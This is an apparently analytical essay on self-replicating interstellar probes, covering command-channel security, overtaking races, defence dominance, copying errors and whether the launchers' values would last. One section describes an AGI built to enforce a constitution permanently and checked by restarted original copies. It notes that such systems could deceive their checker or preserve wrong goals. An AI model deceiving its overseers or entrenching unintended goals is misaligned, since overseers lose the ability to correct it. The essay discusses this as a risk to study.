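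The secret key would have to stay secret for a very long time. People have used public-key signatures only since the 1970s. For Andromeda, the scheme might have to resist attack for 25,000 years at home, plus the 2.5 million years in which somebody at the other end could be trying to break it. Keys also get lost. If the holders of a key had a 1% chance of losing it each century, it would have about an 8% chance of lasting 25,000 years. The replicators could accept new keys signed with the old ones, but a thief who held the current key even briefly could then sign a new key of their own. A replicator in Andromeda that received two conflicting orders, both properly signed, would have to wait five million years for an answer from home.

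Someone could therefore use a channel meant to keep humanity's options open to take those options away. MacAskill describes in his Forethought essay how rulers might make brief control permanent, by using ten secure years to arrange the next twenty and those twenty to arrange the next forty. A government that seized the key to the channel could do the same on a far larger scale. Ord mentions a related danger, that an ideology or a war that starts in one settlement can spread to the rest while settlements can still influence one another.

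Several precautions would make the key less tempting. The replicators could require signatures from most of a group of rival states, so that no government could give orders alone. MacAskill suggests that countries might enforce treaties with AI systems that each side could inspect, and replicators built to uphold such a treaty could reject an order that broke it. *Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty* (2023) argues more generally that governance will have to develop along with the ability to fly interstellar missions. But the first list of key-holders would have to be decided before launch, because the probe must carry it from the start.

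The replicators might also act only on an order that they had received continuously for a thousand years. That delay would be trivial for another galaxy, and it would give the rightful key-holders time to contradict a thief. Or the builders could design the replicators to accept only one command from home, an order to stop. A thief could then shut the settlements down but could not put them to use. Even that power would appeal to some people. Olson imagines a movement so opposed to cosmic expansion that it sends out its own probes just to keep everyone else off other worlds, and such a movement would want to use a stop command.

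### What no later message can undo

A message can change only what a replicator does next. Sandberg points out that a civilisation able to turn matter into energy could destroy its resources rather than let an invader have them, and no later order would bring them back. A replicator following its original instructions might do something equally irreversible, such as dismantling a planet with life on it or sending more probes to places the new orders cannot reach in time. At the speed Armstrong and Sandberg estimate, it could dismantle a whole planet within 31 years of landing.

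Cautious builders could design the probe to take reversible steps first. It might land on one lifeless asteroid, build its receiver there and leave everything else alone until it heard from home. That would use a tiny part of the star system's material and keep almost every option open.

A settlement would be much harder to reverse once people lived in it. Olson's probes carry the information to rebuild human bodies and minds at their destination. Once the probes have done so, an order to close the settlement would mean removing or killing its inhabitants, who never agreed to take instructions from Earth and may have reached their own conclusions.

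## Whether a later launch could overtake or displace the first

Even if nobody can recall a probe or change its orders, people at home can send a faster one after it. Heller (2017), in *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel*, mentions a 1944 science-fiction story in which a crew takes 500 years to reach Alpha Centauri and finds it already settled by people who left Earth later. Self-replicating probes launched early could be overtaken in the same way, so even an irreversible launch might determine very little.

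### How long a faster probe can wait

The deadline for a faster probe has the same form as the deadline for a message. If the first probe travels at speed *v*₁ towards a destination at distance *L*, a probe that leaves a time *d* later at speed *v*₂ gets there first if

*d* < *L*/*v*₁ − *L*/*v*₂.

The right-hand side is the overtaking window. It is always shorter than the deadline for a message, because no probe can travel faster than light. The table gives the window for three pairs of speeds, ignoring the expansion of space.

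| Destination | Distance (light years) | 0.5c, then 0.99c | 0.50c, then 0.51c | 0.99c, then 0.995c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha Centauri | 4.4 | 4.4 years | 63 days | 8 days |
| Across the Milky Way | 100,000 | 99,000 years | 3,900 years | 510 years |
| Andromeda | 2.5 million | 2.5 million years | 98,000 years | 12,700 years |
| Perseus–Pisces supercluster | 230 million | 228 million years | 9 million years | 1.2 million years |

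Olson uses the case of 0.50c against 0.51c to warn would-be conquerors that launching first does not guarantee victory. A rival whose probes are faster by 1% of the speed of light reaches the nearest large galaxy about 100,000 years earlier, so a head start of a decade or a millennium would not keep the first probes ahead. A probe of the same mass needs only 5% more kinetic energy at 0.51c than at 0.50c. If it has to brake with one of Armstrong and Sandberg's fission rockets, it also needs about 40% more mass, but a magnetic sail would avoid most of that increase.

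Close to the speed of light, extra energy adds much less speed. Going from 0.99c to 0.995c takes 48% more energy per kilogram, and an antimatter rocket able to stop from the higher speed is nearly twice as heavy, so the launch needs about 2.7 times as much energy. The window for overtaking a first probe to Andromeda is 12,700 years if it travels at 0.995c, compared with 2.5 million years at 0.5c.

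A first probe could in principle be fast enough to leave almost no time for a later one to launch and overtake it. For a very fast probe travelling *L* light-years, this window is at most about *L*/2*γ*² years, where *γ* is the probe's Lorentz factor, even if the pursuer travels at nearly the speed of light. Sandberg calculates that the gas between the stars would heat a one-metre cube to the melting point of iron at a Lorentz factor of about 12, but that a metre-long rod with a front of one square centimetre could reach 96. To overtake a first probe that fast, a pursuer would have to launch within 136 years if the destination were Andromeda, or within about 12,500 years if it were Perseus–Pisces.

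The expansion of space mostly helps the faster probe. A coasting probe launched at 0.5c never gets beyond about 4 billion light years, however early it leaves. Stuart Armstrong calculated for Sandberg that stopping to refuel once every billion years would extend this range to about 7.5 billion light years, nearly as far as a craft that never lost speed. A head start can also become permanent if the first group settles galaxies that then pass out of range of everyone still at home, but a delay of a few centuries affects only galaxies at the very edge of the reachable region.

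The first group to reach a galaxy may also not be the first to reach all its stars. Suppose a single probe lands in the middle of a galaxy like ours with a lead of 10,000 years, and its descendants spread at half the speed of light without pausing to build. When the rival arrives, those descendants hold a region 5,000 light years in radius, about 1% of the area of the galaxy's disc. A rival that had aimed probes at many parts of the galaxy could take most of the rest. The first group could prevent this by scattering its own probes too, but it would have to launch many more of them. Olson therefore says that whether a lead of 100,000 years is enough to take a whole galaxy depends on how the probes disperse.

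### Who wins a race

The window limits how late a faster probe can leave, but it doesn't determine who will have the faster probe. In *Space races*, Sandberg considers two groups of the same species who start from the same place and want as much of the universe as possible. He assumes that both have reached the limits of technology, so they can automate anything that happens in nature, convert matter entirely into energy and aim accurately at very distant targets. He also assumes that nobody can take resources someone else has already claimed.

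A group starts with a mass *R*. It makes a fraction *f* of this into probes and converts the rest into energy to launch them. The energy available is (1 − *f*)*Rc*², and the probes need (*γ* − 1)*fRc*². Setting the two equal gives *γ* = 1/*f*, and therefore

*v* = *c*√(1 − *f*²).

A group that makes half its mass into probes and converts all the rest into their kinetic energy can launch them at 0.87c. If it makes only a tenth into probes, they travel at 0.995c, but it has a fifth as many. No real launcher would come close to this efficiency, though any group with a fixed budget would still have to choose between more probes and faster ones.

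If each group can see what the other is doing, the one with more resources reaches every destination first. Suppose the poorer group makes half its mass into probes and uses the rest as energy to launch them at 0.87c. A group with twice the resources can send the same number of equally heavy probes to the same places with three times as much launch energy. Its probes travel at 0.97c and reach Andromeda about 300,000 years earlier.

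The poorer group could instead send fewer, faster probes to a handful of attractive targets. If the richer group notices, it can also concentrate on those targets and still get there first, although it may have to leave some other places until later. Otherwise, it may lose the targets. Sandberg therefore expects secrecy to matter, and expects both sides to choose some targets at random so that neither can predict the other's choices.

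A limit on speed also helps the poorer group. Once dust or radiation prevents anyone from going faster, a group with extra energy can launch more probes but not faster ones. Each side is then gambling that its own probes will survive, and Sandberg compares them to lottery tickets. The poorer group might send probes that will probably fail, because a few could get through and arrive first. The richer group can then keep the safe targets for itself and leave the riskier ones to its rival.

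Sandberg's argument for launching early and secretly follows from this. Over a billion light years, at close to the speed of light, a probe that is faster by one billionth of the speed of light arrives about a year sooner, which justifies waiting up to a year to build it. Sensible groups would therefore keep waiting until technology stopped improving. But if everyone waits that long, the richest group wins, so a poorer one might do better to launch secretly before then. He says only that this "may be desirable", and the overtaking window suggests that it rarely would be. A group that launched at 0.5c would have to keep its secret for about two and a half million years to keep Andromeda from a rival with probes at 0.99c. Secrecy would help a group much more if its probes already travelled at close to the maximum speed, or if it wanted only nearby stars.

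A group that thought it had no rivals would plan very differently. Sandberg works out how to reach every destination within range while making the last arrival as early as possible. The best plan has every probe arrive at the same time, because any energy used to reach a near galaxy sooner could instead speed up a probe to a far one. If the expansion of the universe is ignored, the probe to Perseus–Pisces then travels at about 1.4% of the speed of light, which would give a rival billions of years to overtake it. An early launcher who expects competition also has to send fast probes to near targets, which leaves less energy for distant ones.

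### Gathering resources first

Resources can also change during the race. In one of Sandberg's examples, two groups want to reach a place 200 light years away. Group 1 has 80% of a solar system's resources, launches straight for the target at 0.83c, and arrives after 240 years. Group 2 has the other 20%, can reach only 0.55c, and would take 361 years.

Group 2 can win by first spreading to nearby stars. Sandberg assumes it gains 0.004 solar systems' worth of resources for every cubic light year it occupies, roughly the density of stars near the Sun. The volume it occupies grows with the cube of time, so it soon has more resources than Group 1. If it then uses them all to launch toward the target, it can arrive after 214 years, 26 years before Group 1. Sandberg's equations imply that it does best to gather resources for about twelve years, by which time it has around five solar systems' worth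 and can launch at nearly 0.99c. If it gathers for less than seven years, it will be too slow to overtake Group 1, and after forty years even a probe travelling at the speed of light would arrive too late.

The calculation leaves out construction time. Sandberg notes that the strategy could fail if putting new resources to use takes too long, and cites an estimate of about forty years from his work with Armstrong. That delay would use up Group 2's entire margin. Over 2 million light years, however, Group 1's journey at 0.83c would take about 400,000 years longer than light, so forty years of construction would hardly matter. Gathering resources first is therefore a poor strategy in a race to a nearby star, though a very good one when the destination is another galaxy.

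Group 1 loses only because it ignores the nearby stars. Sandberg points out that it could have sent faster probes to those stars, claimed them and then launched for the distant target. The people still deliberating at home are in a similar position. They have more resources than the group that left, but they could lose that advantage if they let that group build an industry around another star.

### When it stops being worth waiting

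The groups in this race already have the best possible technology, but a group deciding whether to launch this century would have to guess how quickly probes will improve. Kennedy (2006), in *Interstellar Travel*, calls this the incentive trap. If travellers always expect a faster ship to pass them, they have a reason never to leave.

Kennedy showed that the trap doesn't last forever. If the top speed grows by a fraction *r* each year, a journey that would now take *τ*₀ years will take *τ*₀/(1 + *r*)ᵗ if the travellers wait *t* years. The total time until arrival is

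*t* + *τ*₀/(1 + *r*)ᵗ.

At first, waiting a year shortens the journey by more than a year. The saving shrinks as the journey gets shorter, and the best time to leave is when waiting another year would save exactly one year of travel. The journey then takes 1/ln(1 + *r*) years. *The Wait Calculation* (Kennedy 2013) points out that a probe launched at this time arrives before any launched earlier or later.

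Kennedy's example is a journey of six light years to Barnard's star. According to Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* (2020), the best plan with growth of 1.4% a year is to leave in about 635 years and travel for 145. Heller gives a somewhat shorter total of 712 years, counted from 2006. The answer depends heavily on the growth rate. Heller found that top speeds grew by 4.72% a year from a steam locomotive of 1804 to Voyager 1, doubling every 15 years. At that rate, waiting gains nothing once a journey takes less than about 22 years.

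For Alpha Centauri this happens at 19.6% of the speed of light, almost exactly the speed assumed earlier for a 30-gram seed. If Heller's growth rate holds, a group able to launch such a seed would gain nothing by waiting for a faster one. The best speed is higher for more distant stars. Once probes can travel at 20% of the speed of light, the quickest way to reach Sirius, 8.6 light years away, is to wait 13 years and travel at 36%.

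Other galaxies are so far away that it is worth waiting for much higher speeds before launching. If the energy available for each probe kept growing at Heller's rate, the best Lorentz factor for a journey to Andromeda would be about 480, which probes would reach about 110 years after they first reached 0.2c. Sandberg's slender rod would already be close to melting at a Lorentz factor of 96, so in practice it is best to wait until probes stop getting faster. A group that wants other galaxies and reasons carefully would therefore hold back while its technology is improving quickly, which gives everyone else more time to deliberate.

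Heller warns that small changes in the growth rate can change the results dramatically. Millis (2011), in *Energy, Incessant Obsolescence, and the First Interstellar Missions*, found that world energy production grew by an average of 1.89% a year between 1980 and 2007. If the energy of probes grew no faster, their speed would grow by less than 1% a year, and it would be worth leaving as soon as a journey took less than about 107 years. In the passage that Centauri Dreams quotes, Kennedy argues that travellers would be wrong to wait for a breakthrough, because progress in one field rarely changes the overall rate of growth. That argument looks weaker if AI can accelerate research in every field at once, as MacAskill expects.

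Millis adds that the trap affects only people who care about arriving first. Anyone who mainly wants to leave Earth, or to make sure some part of humanity survives elsewhere, can ignore it. A sect that regarded the launch as a religious duty might send slow probes and not mind being overtaken, and those probes would be the easiest for the rest of humanity to overtake.

### Whether a latecomer could evict a settler

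If the first probe arrives first, a later one might still try to take the territory by force. Sandberg thinks this would be irrational for anyone who wanted the territory's resources, because the settler could destroy them first and the invader's large effort would be wasted. Because of this scorched-earth threat, he treats claimed resources as safe.

The settler's threat to burn up its star system may not deter an invader with goals other than resources, an exception Sandberg makes. The deliberating majority might be such an invader. If it had concluded that a settlement was running a system of mass torture, it might prefer a ruined star system to a functioning one. The settler would also lose everything by carrying out the threat, though an invader might believe a machine that had orders to do so regardless of the consequences. A replicator that had landed only a year earlier, with a small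 factory on one asteroid, would not be able to carry out the threat.

MacAskill's argument that the first owners of star systems could keep them indefinitely relies on defenders having a more general advantage. New weapons have ended such advantages in the past, but he points out in his Forethought essay that a civilisation may eventually run out of things to discover. If defence is still easier than attack at that point, no later invention can change that. Owners might sell or give away some systems, but the final distribution would still depend heavily on the initial one.

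The most detailed case for a defender's advantage is *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* (2025), an essay by the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who notes that he is not a physicist. He imagines a war between the Milky Way and Andromeda, each under a civilisation that uses the energy of its whole galaxy, and considers three kinds of weapon. Rob Wiblin, a presenter at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, goes through them in a talk on the essay:

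- Lasers give no warning, but their operators see a target as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. They must therefore predict about 5 million years of movement. They could hit a star or a planet, whose path is predictable, but not a habitat that keeps changing course.
- High-speed projectiles can steer towards a target as they approach. But one launched from Andromeda at 0.9c would arrive more than 250,000 years after the light from its launch, and the defenders would only have to push it slightly off course.
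- Invasion ships have to slow down, and so must carry brakes as well as weapons. In a passage that Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) reprints, Millidge says a large fleet might be braking for thousands of years, with its exhaust pointing at the defenders. Magnetic sails would give it away too.

An anonymous critique, *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, accepts the conclusion but rejects several steps in the argument for it. It argues that the lasers would need far larger mirrors than Millidge allows. This seems right, since focusing infrared light on an Earth-sized planet in Andromeda would require an array of mirrors nearly 2 million kilometres across, about five times the distance to the Moon. The critique also says that deflecting a million-tonne projectile would take about 10²⁰ joules, far more than a nudge. But launching that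 projectile at 0.9c takes about 10²⁶ joules, so the defender still uses only about a millionth as much energy as the attacker.

A more serious objection in the critique is that Millidge assumes two equally strong sides, when real opponents would usually be unequal. Millidge himself limits his conclusion to sides that are equally capable and equally paranoid, and says an attacker could destroy a young civilisation with much less effort. Wiblin thinks whoever takes a galaxy first will probably keep it, but only once they have spread out and prepared, and that a species confined to one planet is about as vulnerable as it could be.

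One writer on space governance has guessed that defending a single star system takes about a fifth of the resources needed to attack it, and perhaps only a twentieth. At the first ratio, a defender with a Dyson swarm could withstand the whole output of an equal swarm using a fifth of its own output. The defender can respond at once with everything it has. An attacker 100 light years away cannot know what defences its weapons will meet, and has to wait a century after they strike to see whether they worked. Clouds of debris around the system would give warning of an attack, and repairing the damage would probably take fewer resources than building the weapons that caused it.

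The fivefold figure is an opinion, not a calculation. Others who also expect defence to have the advantage worry that the most efficient structures, such as Dyson swarms, would be easy targets because they cannot dodge. Even if the figure is correct, it doesn't make the first allocation permanent. A power with a hundred star systems would have a hundred times the resources of a neighbour with one, and could use them to attack that neighbour and then move on to the next. MacAskill's conclusion holds only if defenders have a much larger advantage, or if settlers are roughly equal in strength or willing to help one another.

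The same writer thinks the balance is quite different just after a landing. For the first twenty years or so, the settler would have no debris clouds and no swarm, and fighting between spacecraft would favour whoever attacked. If the settler needs a time *B* to build up its defences, a latecomer can still win if it leaves within

*d* < *L*/*v*₁ − *L*/*v*₂ + *B*.

A seed's vulnerability after arrival matters most for nearby stars. A seed travelling to Alpha Centauri at 0.2c would arrive before a pursuer at 0.99c that left more than 17 or 18 years after it. If the seed remained vulnerable for 20 years after arriving, the pursuer could leave up to 37 years after it and still reach it in time. For Andromeda, another 20 years makes no practical difference.

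A pursuer sent only to destroy the seed's factory wouldn't need brakes, so it could be lighter and faster than a settler. One kilogram at 0.99c has the energy of about 130 million tonnes of TNT. But the pursuer would first have to find the factory, which might be on any of thousands of asteroids. The attack would also fail if the replicator had already sent copies to several other asteroids.

Defence-dominance favours whoever arrives first, even if they launched later. If the majority's probes overtook the early ones and had centuries to prepare, the early probes would have to brake in full view of an established defender.

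### What a first launch could secure

Whether the majority can catch up depends on how long it waits and how much faster its probes are. If it launches a time *D* after the first group, it can get ahead only at destinations farther away than

*L* = *D* / (1/*v*₁ − 1/*v*₂).

Anything closer belongs to the first group, provided its probes work and it can hold what it takes. In the extreme case in the table's last row, the first probe travels as fast as Sandberg's slender rod could, and the pursuer travels at almost the speed of light.

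| First probe | Later probe | Secure if others launch 500 years later | Secure if others launch 10,000 years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5c | 0.99c | 505 light years | 10,100 light years |
| 0.50c | 0.51c | 12,750 light years | 255,000 light years |
| 0.99c | 0.995c | 98,500 light years | 2 million light years |
| 0.99995c | almost c | 9 million light years | 184 million light years |

With a wait of 500 years, the first group secures between a small neighbourhood of the Sun and nearly the whole Milky Way in the first three cases. In the fourth, it also secures Andromeda and the rest of the Local Group. But even a sphere with a radius of 184 million light years extends only about a ninetieth of the way to the edge of the reachable universe and contains less than two millionths of its volume. As long as the majority can launch faster probes, it could lose the stars around us, and possibly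 our galaxy, to an early launch, but very little of the rest of the reachable universe.

If the first group's probes already travel as fast as any probe can, later probes cannot overtake them. In the galaxies the first group targets, others can get ahead only where its probes fail or are too few to cover the galaxy. A small group is unlikely to gain such a lead from Earth, because it would have to finish developing the technology before anyone else and find enough energy to send probes to a great many galaxies. It could do so more easily from another star.

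That possibility makes the available time much shorter than it appears from the table. On the earlier timetable, a seed sent to Alpha Centauri at 0.2c has a full Dyson swarm 53 years after departure. If its industry then launches probes at the maximum speed, people at home can match it only if their own probes leave at about the same time, give or take the 4.4 years light takes to travel between the two stars. To have their own swarm by then, they would have to start building within about 22 years of the seed's departure, roughly when it lands. They might also destroy the seed's industry before it launched, but their weapon would have to leave within about 48 years of the seed's departure.

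The majority would therefore need to keep control of most of the solar system's energy and industry, which the first group would have a strong motive to attack. It would have to track the early probes to learn their speed, and keep developing faster ones while it deliberated. It would also need to be free to launch those faster probes before the deliberation ended. If everyone had promised not to, those who kept the promise could not compete with a group that broke it.

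Humanity would not have to finish deliberating within 53 years, because it could send probes that claim their destinations and then wait for instructions from home.

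## Whether the values sent with the probes would last

A group whose probes arrive first and keep what they take must still ensure that its instructions govern the settlements they build. The instructions must survive a long flight and then being copied billions of times. Whatever mind runs each settlement must interpret them as the group intended, and settlements that obey them must not lose out to those that don't.

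### Keeping the instructions intact

Radiation can flip a stored bit from 0 to 1 or back. Engineers guard against this by storing the same bit several times. Suppose a probe keeps three copies of each bit and goes by the majority. If each copy has a probability *p* of being wrong, independently of the others, the majority is wrong only when at least two copies are:

3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³ ≈ 3*p*².

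If the chance *p* that a given bit in a copy is wrong is one in a million, the majority of three copies is wrong about three times in a trillion. A set of instructions a trillion bits long, which would fit on an ordinary laptop, would contain about a million errors in a single copy. Majority voting among three copies would leave about three. With five copies, the majority is wrong with a probability of about 10*p*³, so the chance of an error anywhere in the instructions is about one in 100,000.

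Errors accumulate if nothing repairs them. Suppose a probe carries a trillion bits of data for 25,000 centuries, and each bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping every century. If the probe keeps three copies of the data and compares them only on arrival, it will get nearly two billion bits wrong. If it compares them every century and corrects any copy that differs from the other two, it will get about 75,000 wrong. With seven copies and the same repairs, the chance of even one error is less than one in a million. At the storage density of DNA, all seven copies would weigh less than a hundred-millionth of a gram.

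Wiley points out that ordinary computers already do something similar. They refresh every bit of working memory many times a second and fix radiation damage as they go, and very few errors escape both detection and correction. But unlike those computers, a probe between galaxies would have little power and nobody to replace failed parts.

The calculation also assumes that the copies fail independently. A large dust grain could destroy them all, and a fault in the vote-counting circuit could corrupt them. Voting also can't correct a mistake that the builders made before launch, because every copy would contain it.

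The same method works when a probe copies itself. Filling the Milky Way would take about 100 billion replications. If each had a one-in-a-million chance of getting any given bit wrong, and each probe carried five copies of its instructions, about a million faults would get past the vote across the galaxy. With nine copies, the chance of even one fault in any probe would be about one in 80,000.

*Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes* (2022) suggests that if faults did get through, a mutated probe might stop recognising its relatives and begin to use them as raw material. This is more likely if the same part of the program both finds resources and recognises other probes, since one fault could then affect both. *Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales* (2013) suggests that such predators would catch few probes, because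 normal ones would be spreading outwards at the same top speed. Their speed would not protect a factory on an asteroid, though.

### Errors in the machines

*Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?* (Kowald, 2016) describes how a line of probes could die out without any change to its software, because the probes become too badly made to follow it. Kowald, a researcher on ageing, took the idea from living cells. Ribosomes, which build a cell's proteins, are partly made of protein themselves, so a ribosome that makes mistakes may build slightly worse ribosomes, which make more mistakes. Below a certain accuracy, quality falls with each generation until the cell can no longer make proteins, a process called an error catastrophe. Above that accuracy, the error rate settles at a steady level, as it normally does in living cells.

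Kowald's model of probes assumes that each generation works a little less well than the one before. After *n* generations, a probe's quality *S* and the time *T* it needs to copy itself are

*S*(*n*) = *q*ⁿ and *T*(*n*) = *k* / (*S*(*n*) − *S*d),

where *q* is the share of quality that each generation keeps, *k* sets the overall pace and *S*d is the quality at which copying stops altogether. In Kowald's example, each generation loses 5%, copying stops at 10% of the original quality, and the first copy takes 500 years. The probes travel at 0.01c between stars five light years apart. They cover the first 100 light years in 29,000 years, take another 114,000 years over the next 100, and never get beyond 225.

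Kowald agrees that engineers could build a probe accurate enough to copy itself indefinitely, but argues that nobody would want to. He assumes that the builders have limited resources, live for a few thousand years at most, and send probes to explore or to warn of threats. They would therefore care mainly about nearby stars and quick results. Greater accuracy would take more equipment and time, so they would choose a faster probe that eventually fails.

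A group trying to decide the future of other galaxies would have different priorities and good reason to devote resources to accuracy, though it might not need many. A factory can check its parts against standards that never wear out, such as the wavelength of light from a particular kind of atom, and melt down any part that fails. Quality therefore need not fall in every generation, although Kowald's model assumes it does.

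The total loss also depends on the number of generations. Armstrong and Sandberg's plan needs only about four to reach nearly every star in a distant galaxy. Even if each generation lost 5% of the previous one's quality, the fourth would still have about 81% of the original quality.

Inside each star system, however, the machines would have to copy themselves through many more generations. Growing from a 30-gram seed to a swarm with half the mass of Mercury takes about 82 doublings. If each doubling cut the machines' quality by 5%, the industry would fail after about 45, when its mass was roughly a billion tonnes, less than a hundred-billionth of a full swarm. The builders would therefore have to solve Kowald's problem before settling even one star system in this way. If they did solve it, the few generations between galaxies would add little risk.

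Random failures are less of a threat than inherited faults. Ellery notes that expansion continues as long as probes replicate faster than they fail. Peacock (2018), in *Fermi and Lotka*, is more doubtful and suggests that the share of probes surviving *n* serious hazards might fall as an inverse power of *n*. If it fell as the inverse square, about one in a hundred would survive ten hazards. But a lineage that doubled between hazards would have grown to about a thousand probes without those losses, so about ten would be left and the expansion would continue.

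### Who interprets the instructions

An instruction can reach another galaxy without error and still have an effect its writers didn't intend. For example, an order to protect human life leaves open whether a digital copy of a person counts as human, so whoever runs the settlement will have to decide.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman propose a mechanism that could keep such decisions faithful to the founders. MacAskill summarises it in his Forethought essay, using the example of a single power that dominates the world and wants to make a constitution permanent. That power would:

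- train an AGI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as its goal;
- let the AGI run the country, or design all police and military machines to obey the constitution and refer disputes to the AGI;
- store copies of the AGI in several places, so that no single accident or attack destroys them all;
- restart an original copy from time to time, to check that the systems enforcing the constitution have kept their goals while learning new things.

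MacAskill compares the last step to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what the US Constitution means, instead of having the Supreme Court interpret it.

Using an AGI to preserve values might work better in a new settlement than in any existing country. A probe that lands in an empty star system faces no rival powers, population or older institutions, and it can bring the original AGI with it. On Earth, values have changed partly because rulers die and can't fully control what the next generation believes. An AGI doesn't age, and if the settlement later creates inhabitants, it could design them to agree with the founders. MacAskill points out that such a regime wouldn't need to watch its citizens, because it would know they would never rebel.

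Developers can't yet reliably give an AI system exactly the goals they intend. If the first AGI had the wrong goals, the copies and checks would preserve them just as well as the right ones.

The original copy would also have the difficult job of judging systems that might have been learning for a million years and know far more than it does. If it relied only on what it knew at launch, they might deceive it, or it might misjudge a situation that nobody had foreseen. If it studied everything that had happened since, its own goals might change as it learned. The settlement could discard that copy and start another, but the new one would face the same problem. Anyone who controlled the computer running the original could also feed it false information or replace it.

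The idea that AI could keep a society stable for billions of years is also an important part of a series of essays arguing that this may be the most important century in history. One of the essays, *Weak point in “most important century”*, lists the idea among the weakest parts of the case, calling the main treatment "pretty hand-wavy" and noting that it rested partly on informal notes by Riedel. Riedel later argued the point at length with Finnveden and Shulman. But nobody has tested the mechanism on even a small society, so the case for it still rests on reasoning about machines that don't exist.

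### Whether settlements would drift apart

Some writers on space governance expect the settlements' values to diverge. Star systems are too far apart to coordinate closely, so these writers expect billions of independent cultures, some of which would come into conflict or do terrible things.

Distance stops settlements from correcting one another, but something else has to change their values in the first place. Human cultures change as people die, children disagree with their parents and new inventions disrupt old ways of life. In settlements run by copies of the same AGI, the most likely causes would be inhabitants who were free to disagree and questions that the constitution left open. Two identical copies might rule differently because they had seen different evidence or considered the questions in a different order. If each copy treated its rulings as precedents, the settlements' values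 could become very different while both copies believed they were following the founders.

Values could drift in enough star systems to cause disasters while most of the galaxy stayed the same. If each of 100 billion systems had a one-in-a-million chance of ever abandoning the founders' values, about 100,000 would do so. Some of those might do terrible things, but the other 99.9999% would remain as the founders intended unless the defectors could take them over. That would be hard if defending a system were much easier than attacking one.

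Drift would also do little to help the people deliberating at home, because a settlement that abandoned its founders' values would not necessarily move towards the conclusions humanity eventually reached. It might if good arguments tend to lead everyone to the same answers. Otherwise, the launch would still have deprived humanity of control over the galaxy and made the galaxy's future harder to predict.

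### Competition to expand fastest

Settlements that kept their founders' values might still lose to others that cared only about expanding. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998) sets out the best-known argument for this. Hanson, an economist, considers settlers who land at a star, build up resources and send seeds on to other stars. He assumes that the settlers' values vary or can mutate, and that each settlement is free to act independently. He also assumes that nobody enforces claims to unsettled stars, so each star goes to whoever arrives first. The argument also depends on the expansion continuing long enough, and far enough from where it began, for small differences in speed to add up.

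Suppose that seeds travel a distance *x* in each generation and that a generation lasts a time *T*, including both the journey and the building at the other end. The frontier then moves at an average speed of *x*/*T*. Each settlement launches *N* seeds, of which one in every *A* survives. If *N*/*A* is greater than one, the settlers have growth to spare. Some of them could launch a little sooner with fewer seeds, or send their seeds farther, and their descendants would pull ahead. This continues until the frontier moves at the highest speed it can sustain,

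*w* = max(*x*/*T*), subject to *N*/*A* ≥ 1.

At that point, on average only one seed from each settlement survives to found another.

Suppose two groups travel at 0.1c between stars ten light years apart. One spends 100 years at each star before sending out more seeds, while the other spends 500 years to build a decent society first. After 100 stops, the slower group is 40,000 years behind, and the faster group has taken nearly everything ahead of the slower one.

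Hanson expects the settlers left behind to inherit the same priorities and hurry after the frontier instead of building lasting civilisations. He compares the expansion to a wildfire that burns through whatever catches easily, which is the burning of the commons in his title. He acknowledges that he has not closely examined what would happen if settlements coordinated or enforced property rights, or if slower settlers with different values followed the first wave.

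Sandberg replies that Hanson's argument relies on short journeys and therefore many generations, whereas the plan he and Armstrong worked out has long journeys and few generations. In the example, a delay of 400 years at each of 100 stops adds up to 40,000 years, but the same delay before a single journey to Andromeda adds only 400. If one site sends probes directly to many galaxies, the first probe to reach each galaxy also carries the same instructions, so selection has almost no differences to act on.

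Sandberg adds that he and Armstrong did not design their plan for speed, and that competition among the settlers could change how they expand. The settlers might stop more often to gather resources, which would add generations, or use far more resources to gain a small lead.

Settlers who care about something other than expansion can also compete by spreading as quickly as possible until nothing is left to claim, and only then using their resources for what they value. The instruction to do this would add almost nothing to a probe's mass. If it slowed the probe by one part in a trillion, the probe would fall less than four days behind over 10 billion light years. The lag could not grow much beyond that, because the reachable universe is finite.

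Waiting until after expansion to act on their values would not help settlers whose values restrict how they may expand. A group that refused to dismantle planets with life on them might have to travel farther for materials or do without them. Competition therefore threatens moral limits on expansion more than plans for what to do afterwards.

Hanson (2008) later argued that the kind of descendants who prevail will depend on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era. A single launch provides some coordination from the start, because one group writes the instructions for every probe. If several rival groups launched at about the same time, selection would have much more variety to act on, and Hanson's argument would apply more strongly.

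### What a launch could fix

The people launching the probes might want to make particular values permanent, such as a religious creed or the aim of creating as much happiness as possible. This is the most demanding goal because the instructions have to survive, the machines have to keep working, the AGI has to interpret the instructions correctly, and the settlements have to withstand competition.

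The launchers could instead fix a procedure for revising values, such as a constitution with rules for amending it. MacAskill says that lasting values may include a recipe for how they should change. The procedure would need the same protection as a creed, but the settlement could use it to correct some of the founders' mistakes. MacAskill suggests that the US Constitution might be an early example. Its liberal values have lasted for 250 years in modified form, and they could last far longer if the United States were first to develop superintelligent AI and built institutions around those values.

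Ownership could last even if the values did not, because a settlement might abandon everything its founders believed and still refuse to give up its galaxy. The launchers would then have decided who controlled the galaxy but not what its owners wanted. MacAskill notes that auctioning star systems, instead of leaving them to whoever arrives first, could let the richest groups of the time lock in their advantage.

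A probe that dismantled an inhabited planet would do permanent harm even if neither the probe nor its values lasted. Using resources too soon could also be a great loss. Sandberg cites an argument he made with Armstrong and Milan Ćirković that a civilisation could get up to 10³⁰ times as much value from the same resources by saving them for the far future, when the universe will be much colder and computation will need less energy. He concludes that settlers need good ground rules before they lose contact with one another. A probe whose instructions were so badly damaged that it could do little more than copy itself might therefore do more lasting harm than one that faithfully carried out a creed.

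### Probes that continue the deliberation

Launchers who are unsure of their own values could tell their probes to claim a galaxy, do nothing irreversible and keep deliberating about what to do with it. This would leave the question open and might even improve the deliberation, because the settlement could think for millions of years and might notice mistakes that everyone at home shared. If careful thought leads people to similar conclusions wherever they start, it wouldn't matter very much who did the thinking.

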